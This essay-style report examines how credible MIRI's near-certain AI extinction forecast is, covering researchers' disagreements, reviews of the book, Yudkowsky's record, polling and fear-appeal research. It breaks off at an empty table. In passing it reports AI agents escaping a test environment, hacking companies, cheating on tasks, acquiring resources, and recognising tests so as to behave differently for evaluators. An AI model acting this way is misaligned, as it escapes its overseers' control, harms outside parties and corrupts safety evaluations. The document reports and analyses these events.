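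This is a strong reply to someone who thinks alignment might succeed. It matters much less to someone who accepts MIRI's forecast, because then nobody would control the superintelligence, so there would be no dictatorship to fear.

The forecast also affects how much benefit people would give up by halting AI development. Under the draft, they could keep existing chatbots and develop specialised medical AI, but would have to wait for anything that needed a more capable general system. Scher and colleagues accept that this would hurt industry and financial markets and give up America's lead. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, people lose little by not building it now. If the risk is 10%, they may be giving up a 90% chance of enormous benefits, perhaps for decades, and some who would have been cured will die in the meantime.

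The most dangerous part of the plan is the use of force. A commenter in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's TIME article, called an agreement enforced this way "very incendiary" and noted that countries never signed a treaty to bomb anyone suspected of having a nuclear reactor. Scher and colleagues answer that states already attack weapons programmes without a treaty, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in June 2025. They argue that spelling out the threat would deter cheating and that written limits would reduce abuse.

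Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. An attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centre could start a war that killed hundreds of millions of people. A leader who thinks a rival's AI project has a 99% chance of killing everyone might accept that risk, while one who puts the chance at 10% might not. So members could agree on the ban but disagree about whether to go to war to enforce it.

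## Whether researchers believe the forecast

Few researchers outside MIRI believe that doom is nearly certain. Many who have argued with Yudkowsky for years think that superintelligence could well kill everyone, but that he is far too sure it will.

Some people do support the near-certain forecast. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House national security official, found *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* persuasive and agreed that humanity would "almost certainly" not survive the creation of superhuman AI. His comment is in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* (2025), a blogger's collection of responses to the book. But Wolfsthal is not an AI researcher, and authors choose which praise to print. Even at MIRI, three of the five researchers who answered the internal survey in about 2021 gave estimates of 70% or less.

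A larger group accepts a serious risk. Mowshowitz would insert "probably" into the book's title. He calls 98% confidence in doom extreme, but "a lot less absurd than 2%". Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, disagrees "quite strongly" with Yudkowsky but still thinks the default path is very dangerous. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris estimated a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes him and describes other critics of AI who see the matter differently. The audience at a book talk laughed when Wennerberg asked why campaigners against data centres had so little to do with those who fear extinction.

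Some people with relevant expertise reject the forecast. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts that AI's current course will lead to extinction, though he allows that this may be "a failure of imagination". The economist Robin Hanson thinks the book's argument proves too much, and that training does reveal something about what an AI will later want. The physicist Shahin Kaveh accepts that superintelligence is possible, but objects in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that writers of extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and two or three vague paragraphs on the killing itself. He does not object to people wanting to understand AI better before developing it much further.

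### Christiano's answer to Yudkowsky

Two weeks after *AGI Ruin* appeared, Paul Christiano replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He accepts that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that there may be no clear alarm beforehand, and that governments could respond uselessly. He also recommends maximising the log odds of survival when things look hopeless, as Yudkowsky had in "Death with Dignity".

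Many of the disagreements are about confidence. Christiano calls several of Yudkowsky's claims "clearly overconfident" or "wildly overconfident", and says Yudkowsky makes much stronger assertions than his arguments support. He also thinks MIRI's failures are weak evidence of how hard alignment is, because society has put very little effort into it.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky underrated politics too. He agreed that it would be an unusual success by historical standards if governments restricted powerful computers, but he thought this much more likely than Yudkowsky thought human survival was. Nobody can consistently hold both of those estimates if such a restriction would save humanity, because

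P(survival) ≥ P(effective restriction)

Someone who gives humanity a 1% chance of survival cannot consistently think an effective restriction is more than 1% likely, because humanity would survive if one were adopted. This is a good objection to what Yudkowsky was saying in 2022. It does not apply to the book's forecast, which is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, so its authors can consistently think a halt is fairly likely.

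Other researchers largely sided with Christiano in the comments. One, who had debated Yudkowsky, thought anyone who understood these ideas well enough to be so certain would find them easier to explain. Another had written a similar list of disagreements when *AGI Ruin* came out but kept it private. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" and urged people to speak up, especially if they thought they had solutions. If others also kept quiet, his forecast met less open criticism than it otherwise would have.

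### Christiano's growing alarm

Christiano has never thought the risk small. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an earlier interview, he used a figure of about 10%, measured as a loss in the expected value of the future, and noted that many people who cared about AI risk would go higher. He guessed that a well-informed effort might halve the risk, and that one extra person might contribute a thousandth of that improvement:

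5% × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

He considered this "a good deal" for one person's work. Researchers who accept a moderate risk therefore don't need a special scale to explain why their work is worthwhile.

In 2023 Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance of a takeover that kills most humans at 11%. He warned that his numbers changed from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure.

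By November 2026 Christiano was much more worried. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when he gave that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He began with the claim he considered most important, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He said a takeover in that time was "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible, as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*.

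A week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three unless they slowed down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These figures are compatible with the coin flip, because a 50% risk spread evenly over three years comes to about 21% a year, and Christiano thought much of the risk lay after the first year.

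Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the board member changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. The board member also cited METR's research on how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic.

This does not mean he accepts MIRI's forecast. His 50% estimate is for a takeover, by which he means that AI systems are in charge and nobody can stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, but he is not predicting a 50% chance of extinction. Patel says Christiano thinks no single current method has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and hopes that AIs will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that plan outright.

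Christiano's proposal is also narrower than the halt MIRI wants. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take months and possibly a year. According to Constantin, Christiano admitted that few people share his view.

Others reached similar conclusions that month. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that humanity could lose control of its future in 2027, which he called unlikely but realistic. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argued that if the leading company failed to solve alignment, avoiding catastrophe could well require a pause or very aggressive pacing within six to twelve months.

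These warnings are more informative about recent events than MIRI's, because Christiano's estimate had room to rise. MIRI's leaders were already so close to 100% that bad news could not raise their estimates much.

### Certainty in the book's reviews

Several reviewers accepted the book's warning but not its certainty. Kelsey Piper, who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, wrote that it proves "a fair bit less than what it states". In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), she says she was unsure both before and after reading the book whether developers could shape an AI's wants well enough to keep people alive. She still thinks it is outrageous that anyone is trying to build superintelligence. To explain Yudkowsky's impatience with calls for more study, she imagines a plane with a 50% chance of crashing, which you would ground before sending for the engineers.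 The example supports a halt without the authors' claim of 98%.

Collier thinks the certainty did more damage. Her main criticism is that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot change their minds. She says they use facts about today's AI when these support their thesis and otherwise rely on pure reason. Their book considers five reasons an AI might spare humanity, including that it might find people useful or keep them as pets. Collier points out that people had already raised all five in 2008 and received the same answers. She believes AI could take over the world, but thinks small differences in how it might do so lead to very different policies.

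Shakeel Hashim objected mainly to the book's style. His *Book Review* for Transformer, a publication about AI, calls the writing "unbearably smug" and says the book presents its policies in the most shocking way possible. He agreed that developers must stop at some point until they know how to make advanced AI safe. But he didn't think the book had explained why an AI with strange goals would necessarily kill everyone, given that humans keep monkeys around. A reader replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species, and that people have mostly valued lumber and farmland above monkeys. That is a fair point about indifference, but it doesn't show that every species must die.

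Will MacAskill's criticism, that the authors confuse imperfect with catastrophic misalignment, also concerns the step from a serious risk to a near-certain one. The blogger Scott Alexander was more favourable. According to Collier, he and Mowshowitz both recommend the book to general readers while being much less certain of its main premise. The journalist Matthew Yglesias doubted that superintelligence was imminent and did not find "0% odds of survival" credible, but he gave the authors credit for stating an unfashionable conclusion. (They actually put survival at roughly 0.5–2%, Mowshowitz notes.)

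Some reviewers disagreed with the book's certainty but still recommended it. Most of these reviewers were already worried about AI, so their reactions are weak evidence of how the certainty affects sceptics. Yudkowsky had acknowledged that it might put some readers off, saying "Will some people be turned off? Maybe" in an interview with Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*.

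MIRI's standing among other safety researchers has suffered more. Collier says most people in the field probably joined it because of Yudkowsky in some way, but that MIRI has become increasingly isolated. Piper compares the split to the one between progressive and centrist Democrats in the United States. The centrist researchers fear that extreme claims put people off, and they want to keep studying AI as it becomes more powerful. Yudkowsky thinks asking for a ban is more popular than warning of extinction and then requesting voluntary audits.

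MIRI's isolation probably has causes besides the forecast. MIRI tells other researchers that their work is almost certainly futile, and it asks for chip limits that many of them consider unworkable. Both positions follow from the forecast, but either would annoy people by itself.

### Yudkowsky's earlier predictions

People who can't judge the technical argument may look at Yudkowsky's record instead. In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel started a long dispute by arguing that it should make them wary of deferring to him. He had written most of his post after "Death with Dignity" appeared. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, gives examples of predictions that were wrong or overconfident:

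- Nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) quotes his deadline as "no later than 2010".
- His own team would be able to build AGI before 2010.
- AI would advance in a sudden leap, in one place, without needing much computing power.

Christiano adds that Yudkowsky bet against the existence of the Higgs boson, which physicists have since found. Yudkowsky also expected powerful AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. According to Collier, he doubted for years that neural networks would amount to much, though he has since admitted that mistake.

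Some of Yudkowsky's defenders conceded that he was systematically overconfident, but they proposed correcting for this and giving real weight to a less confident version of his views, instead of simply trusting more cautious people. Both sides also distinguished originality from calibration, since someone can be very good at noticing which ideas deserve attention and still assign them inaccurate probabilities. Reflecting on the discussion later, Garfinkel wrote that he should have either dropped his post's overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

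Critics picked these failures, so they are not a fair sample, and some date from when Yudkowsky was still hoping to build superintelligence himself. His mistakes about AI are the most relevant. He was too sure that there would be a sudden leap, which would leave people little chance to learn from weaker systems. His record is a good reason to distrust a figure of 98%. But somebody can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right", as The Guardian's reviewer put it, and the record doesn't show what the right figure is.

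Superforecasters, who give the lowest estimates of extinction risk, also have a poor recent record of predicting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters' low risk estimates may therefore depend partly on expecting AI to improve too slowly. But predicting the speed of progress accurately would not be enough to predict what a superintelligence would do.

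### One year after the book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, published on 16 September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien review the year since the book came out. They write that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. They also write that groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access.

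Authors who review their own forecast have an obvious reason to emphasize events that support it. Harford describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods worked poorly but who heavily advertised his successes. Still, the OpenAI incidents support two of the book's claims, that AI systems act as though they have goals and that these may not be the goals their makers intended.

The incidents also support Christiano, because OpenAI's agents misbehaved while people could still stop and investigate them. In 2022 he disputed Yudkowsky's argument that people would not see many alignment problems in advance, and thought that researchers could study deceptive AI before it became deadly. A year in which AI agents broke out and everyone survived is therefore evidence against the view that AI is harmless, but it is not much evidence that the chance of doom is 98% rather than 50%.

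### If alignment appears to improve

When MIRI announced its new strategy in January 2024, a commenter warned against basing the whole campaign on the claim that alignment is hard. If researchers then seemed to make progress within a few years, either because the progress was real or because most people couldn't tell it was fake, MIRI and its allies could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other warnings about AI.

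A commenter called orthonormal answered that MIRI should say what it believes, and that if alignment turned out to be easier than MIRI claimed, people should trust MIRI less on other subjects and give more weight to the organisations that had judged the difficulty better. A MIRI staff member, who had drafted almost the same reply, added that MIRI's public statements also made other points and that some colleagues were much more hopeful than Soares. The staff member also said that the case for government intervention would look much weaker without the premise that alignment would take too long.

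That answer is honest and deals well with real progress, but it doesn't help with fake progress. Suppose a company trains its AI to pass every published safety test without changing what the AI would do if it could seize power. The public would think that the problem was solved and that MIRI had been wrong, even though MIRI had been right. To prevent this, MIRI would have to say beforehand which results it would count as real progress and which it would not.

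### Testing the forecast in advance

Christiano argued that if twenty years of experience had given Yudkowsky better intuitions about AI, Yudkowsky should be able to predict events better than people without those intuitions. Christiano offered to make competing predictions on any questions that Yudkowsky thought would test this. He complained that Yudkowsky's predictions tended to apply only at some later point, which made Yudkowsky's record "impossible to assess".

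Events can settle some of their disagreements. Christiano understood Yudkowsky to expect AI to improve itself extremely fast before it could make superhuman contributions in other fields. Christiano expected AI's ability to improve itself to grow gradually. By late 2026, AI systems had produced hundreds of new mathematical results and were helping with AI research, without a sudden explosion in self-improvement, which fits Christiano's view better. His more important prediction, that AI would greatly speed up alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous, remains unsettled.

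Forecasts are easier to check when they include measurable near-term predictions. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly improves to superintelligence during 2027, includes many such predictions for the years before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, the jump to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75%. These grades test the scenario's schedule but not whether superintelligence would kill people.

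The AI Risks Outlook, a project Philip Tetlock works on, covers harms from AI ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger disasters from the smaller ones.

MIRI's theory doesn't predict that smaller disasters will lead up to human extinction. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone before weaker AI has killed a million people. The small number of deaths from AI so far is consistent with both his view and the view that AI is safe. If weaker AI did kill a million people and everyone else survived, this would refute one of Yudkowsky's clearest predictions, though few people would become less afraid of AI as a result.

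Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu go further in *Mechanize Work’s essay on unfalsifiable doom*, arguing that no evidence could count against the book's case. They are not neutral, since critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. Their claim is too strong, because research can support or undermine individual steps of the argument. But it is partly fair when the book's authors treat an AI's bad behaviour as a warning and its good behaviour as something a dangerous AI would also show.

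Evidence can't count in only one direction. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 90% chance that a planned AI will be deadly. They expect a deadly AI to misbehave in tests 80% of the time and a safe one 50% of the time. If it misbehaves, they should raise their estimate to

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 94%

If it behaves well, they have to lower it:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 78%

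The second change depends on the AI not knowing that it is being tested. Christiano said in one of his Toronto lectures that AI systems can already notice when they are being tested and are adjusting their behaviour to suit the evaluator (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a deadly AI could recognise every test, it could behave exactly as a safe one would, so passing would leave the estimate at 90%.

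## Press coverage and public opinion

Most people hear about AI doom from books, the news and social media, and will never study the technical dispute over alignment. The most widely seen warning came from outside MIRI. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Many Americans now tell pollsters they fear this, but when a magazine asked voters that summer which issues mattered most to them, very few chose AI.

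### Sales, endorsements and reviews

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller on its release in September 2025, ranking seventh on the New York Times list for print and e-book nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a discussion on LessWrong. One commenter there wondered what the rank meant, since the book had few reviews on Amazon. A book can rank high with only a few thousand sales a week. In one week that July, the top title on Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) sold 38,357 copies and the second sold 6,255, so the eighth would have sold fewer than that.

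Yudkowsky and Soares's book also drew praise from well-known people outside AI research. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, called it a compelling account of the risks that highly advanced AI "could pose". The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote of "very real risks", and Suzanne Spaulding, a former Homeland Security official, said the issue demanded attention. Someone who put the probability of doom at 10% could have made any of these comments. Wolfsthal was unusual in repeating the claim that doom is nearly certain, so the endorsements mostly show that respected outsiders take the risk seriously.

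The press was divided. The New Yorker and The Guardian both included Yudkowsky and Soares's book in their lists of the best books of 2025. The most hostile review was *The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025), in the British magazine The Spectator. Ball granted that the book explains current AI models deftly, but thought it skipped the essential step of explaining why safeguards would inevitably fail and why people would necessarily die. The book does argue for both claims, largely through analogies and stories. Ball disliked those too, and compared its parables to "a school play about road safety".

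He was harsher about the policy. In his view, asking nuclear powers to attack countries that do forbidden AI research would have a huge chance of starting a nuclear war, which would itself kill everyone. MIRI's draft treaty, published a month later, put inspections and sanctions first but kept military strikes as a last resort, so it only partly addresses this objection.

Ball also noted that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction had inspired Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm involved in the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. Such associations may affect whom readers trust, though they have no bearing on whether superintelligence would kill people. In *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, an October 2026 blog post at Talking Points Memo, a political journalist recommended a report on AI risk by the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the US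 government, and agreed with its call for public control of AI. The journalist then checked the footnotes and found that most led back to Yudkowsky, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Will MacAskill and Toby Ord, or institutes associated with them. The journalist considered these people's values questionable and their thinking sloppy, but did not know whom to trust instead.

The journalist already favoured strict regulation and accepted that the danger might be real, but distrusted the people warning about it and so was unsure how large it was. The journalist's complaint is about a whole circle of thinkers, some of them far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, so the near-certain forecast can't be the only cause of that distrust.

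### From the 2023 peak to September 2026

Public discussion of AI doom first peaked in 2023, the year of Yudkowsky's TIME article, the open letter on a six-month pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but interest then faded. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026), the introduction to an interview with Soares, says that people began using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties, and "just stopped talking about the end of the world".

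That is one interviewer's impression rather than a count of news stories. But it dates from March 2026, six months after the book came out, which suggests that the bestseller had not renewed most people's interest in the subject. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the same fears, opened in American cinemas that month.

The subject returned to the news in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Coxon resigned on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for about three years at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

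Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his estimate of over 10% within a decade in a reply to Coxon. He said Coxon was correct and wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Coxon's warning had over 150 million views within two days. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the figure at 169 million by 13 September. Views count each appearance of a post on a screen, so fewer people than that saw it. The story quickly spread beyond the technology press. The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, and an arts reporter asked Forlini what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". On 15 September, in *What to make of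 warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, Brumfiel (2026) told American public radio listeners that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the past week.

### An insider and the outsiders

Yudkowsky had said for years that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Coxon said that it could, and Hubinger put the probability at a small fraction of Yudkowsky's figure. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) asks why one post by an unknown and fairly inexperienced researcher drew more attention than all the earlier warnings combined.

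People may trust a warning more when the speaker gives up or risks something by making it. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares shortly before the company was due to go public, and Forlini thought this protected him from the charge of profiting from what he condemned. Hubinger was criticising the company that still employed him. MIRI's leaders, by contrast, have spent their careers on this danger, so the public learns little from another alarming statement by them.

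Being an insider can't fully explain the attention Coxon's posts received. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and interest still faded afterwards. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in 2024 and publicly warned about the company's priorities. Coxon's posts had 28 times as many views as Leike's, by paddo's calculation, even though Leike was more senior. However, Leike wrote mainly about OpenAI neglecting safety rather than about everyone dying.

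Timing probably mattered more. Forlini and The Ringer both point to the escaped agents, which gave people a real example of AI doing what would be a crime if a person did it. Forlini also cites worries about jobs and data centres' energy use. It also helped that Hubinger agreed quickly and that chief executives joined in. Dario Amodei published a long essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg agreed with him.

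*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how the incident affected someone who makes videos for an AI safety organisation. The writer found *AGI Ruin* intellectually convincing in 2022 but did little about it. The book left the writer "distinctly underwhelmed", and its story of an AI deciding to escape during a test seemed ridiculous. After something similar happened at OpenAI, the writer came to see a serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds. This is the account of one person already working in the field, but it is rare for someone to have encountered both the forecast and the incident and be able to say which changed their mind.

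The forecast may still have helped. The writer saw the agents' behaviour as an example of instrumental convergence, an idea Yudkowsky had spent years explaining. The distinction between outsiders and insiders is also not entirely clear, since Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic.

Coxon's warning reached the most people, but he asked the public for almost nothing. His main appeal was to other researchers, whom he urged to consider calling for different conditions. MIRI, by contrast, has a draft treaty with numerical limits. Forlini complained that Coxon's warning was vague and offered no proof, no legislation and no particular project to shut down. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she thought would lead to terrible policy.

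The comparison does not show that a 10% forecast is more persuasive than a 98% one, because the speakers, timing and medium all differed. A free post on X can reach more people than a book. Coxon gave no probability, and The Ringer suspected that Hubinger had pulled his "out of thin air".

### What Americans say about extinction

The longest run of comparable polls comes from YouGov, which in April 2023 asked American adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the answers from late 2024. A month before the book came out, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead asked people to choose up to three likely causes of extinction.

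Other pollsters asked different questions in 2026. The magazine The Argument surveyed registered voters in early summer. The polling firm Public First polled Americans for the news site Politico a few days after Coxon resigned. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports the main result. The last poll in the table is Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September.

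| Pollster and date | Respondents | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, November 2023 | 1,989 adults | Same | 43% |
| MarketingProfs, November–December 2024 | 1,110 adults | Same | 36% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |
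| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | AI is likely to cause extinction | 27% |
| Common Dreams, September 2026 | Public First's online sample | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Much of the difference between 16% and 73% comes from the wording. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can be very concerned about it without thinking it likely. When people had to pick the most likely causes of extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 22% an asteroid, all ahead of AI.

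A sizeable minority of Americans say they agree with MIRI. According to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, 17% of respondents to the Public First poll thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. Near-certainty is therefore probably more common among the public than among AI researchers.

These answers may not reflect settled beliefs, though. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 25% thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes a survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025, a month after the book came out. In that survey, 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least a tenth of respondents must have expected AI to destroy humanity while thinking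 it would probably never be smarter than people. Those beliefs are compatible, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the danger comes from AI that is smarter than people.

Concern about extinction and press attention both fell between 2023 and late 2024. Concern was rising again by June 2025, when YouGov measured a higher level than in March. The book came out in September, so it cannot have caused that rise.

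By September 2026, concern that AI could end humanity had risen among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A YouGov poll taken from 18 to 21 September found a similar split over AI's risks in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called those risks very serious. Both groups had access to the same books and viral posts, so party loyalty may have shaped how people received them. President Trump dismissed the September warnings as part of a conspiracy against AI.

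Broader measures of opinion hardly moved. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share who said so jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. It was 50% in 2025, before the book and the film came out, and 52% in June 2026, after both. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 55% in March, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), so neither the escaped agents nor Coxon's resignation seems to have changed it.

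These polls can't show how much of the new fear of extinction is due to MIRI. Between the 2024 and 2026 rounds of YouGov's question, the book came out, AI improved quickly, OpenAI's agents escaped and Coxon resigned, while people were also arguing about jobs and data centres. Pollsters would have needed to ask the same question shortly before and after each event to estimate its effect, and even that might not have separated events that were only weeks apart. Experiments that randomly assign people to see different warnings can separate these causes better.

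### Support for slowing down, and for stopping

Most Americans wanted slower AI development long before Coxon resigned. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection compiled by the advocacy group Public Citizen, includes an August 2023 poll in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development down. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, the figure was 66%. The questions differ, but there is no sign that the book produced a large increase in support.

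Support for stopping AI development depends on the other options a poll offers. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. In the Public First poll, 48% agreed with pausing more advanced systems because today's are advanced enough, and 31% wanted to continue because of the benefits. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published ten days after Coxon resigned, also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

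Many people who tell a pollster they support a pause may therefore want pacing instead. The questions are also milder than MIRI's proposal, since a pause until AI is proven safe sounds temporary. None of them mentions a worldwide halt that could last for decades, or the possible bombing of data centres to enforce it.

Asking for mandatory safety rules is less politically risky than asking for a halt. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, found that voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative it offered, with little difference between the parties. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. People also often have a different threat in mind from the one MIRI describes. Asked which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents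 acting on their own.

Rivalry with other countries reduces support for slowing AI development somewhat, but less than politicians might expect. In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Public First poll, which posed a starker choice, 43% would accept the United States falling behind if that made AI safer, and 37% would rather take the risk to stay in the lead.

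Few voters seem ready to choose a candidate based on AI policy, even if they tell pollsters that AI is a threat. In The Argument's poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. Even if all of that 6% expected extinction, more than three-quarters of those who expected it would have ranked two other issues above AI. Some may think extinction is far off, or that no politician can prevent it.

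That poll was taken before the September warnings, and the number may have grown since. Discussing the results, The Argument's staff recalled that polls did not show how badly the end of the constitutional right to abortion would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. Voters may react to AI the same way once the danger feels real to them, though one participant in the discussion worried that this would take a crisis. If Yudkowsky is right, the crises voters see before superintelligence arrives will be fairly small, like the escape of OpenAI's agents.

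## Whether certain doom moves people to act or to give up

Many voters who think AI is likely to cause extinction still rank other issues above it. Psychologists have studied the gap between fear and action since the 1950s, mostly by warning people about smoking, cancer and infectious diseases. Messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat, called fear appeals, usually have a modest effect in the intended direction. They tend to work better when they also include a way to reduce the danger.

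MIRI's forecast may therefore affect governments and alignment researchers differently. MIRI's leaders tell governments that a treaty could save everyone, but they tell researchers that alignment work will almost certainly fail.

### Threat and efficacy

A standard explanation of how people respond to fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If the danger seems minor or remote, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they consider whether they can do anything about it.

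According to psychologists, whether people respond to certain doom by acting or giving up depends on whether they believe that an available action would work ("response efficacy") and that they are able to take it ("self-efficacy"). A smoker might be certain that quitting prevents lung cancer and equally certain that they can't quit.

Frightened people tend to act when they see something useful they can do. Otherwise, they try to get rid of the fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or resenting the person who warned them.

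Witte and Allen (2000) found both reactions in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*. Strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones. They changed behaviour most when paired with a convincing message about what to do, and produced the most defensive responses when that message was weak.

### How large the effects are

Researchers usually report the effect of a fear appeal as

d = (average score with the fear appeal − average score without it) / standard deviation

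The score might measure people's attitudes, their intentions or what they actually do. The comparison group sees a milder message or none at all.

The largest of these meta-analyses, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), covers 127 articles and 27,372 people. The average effect was d = 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the people who didn't.

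Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, used much stricter criteria. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour, and found six. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people and checked whether each message said that the recommended action works.

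| Meta-analysis | Comparisons | Outcomes | Effect of fear with efficacy | Effect of fear without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
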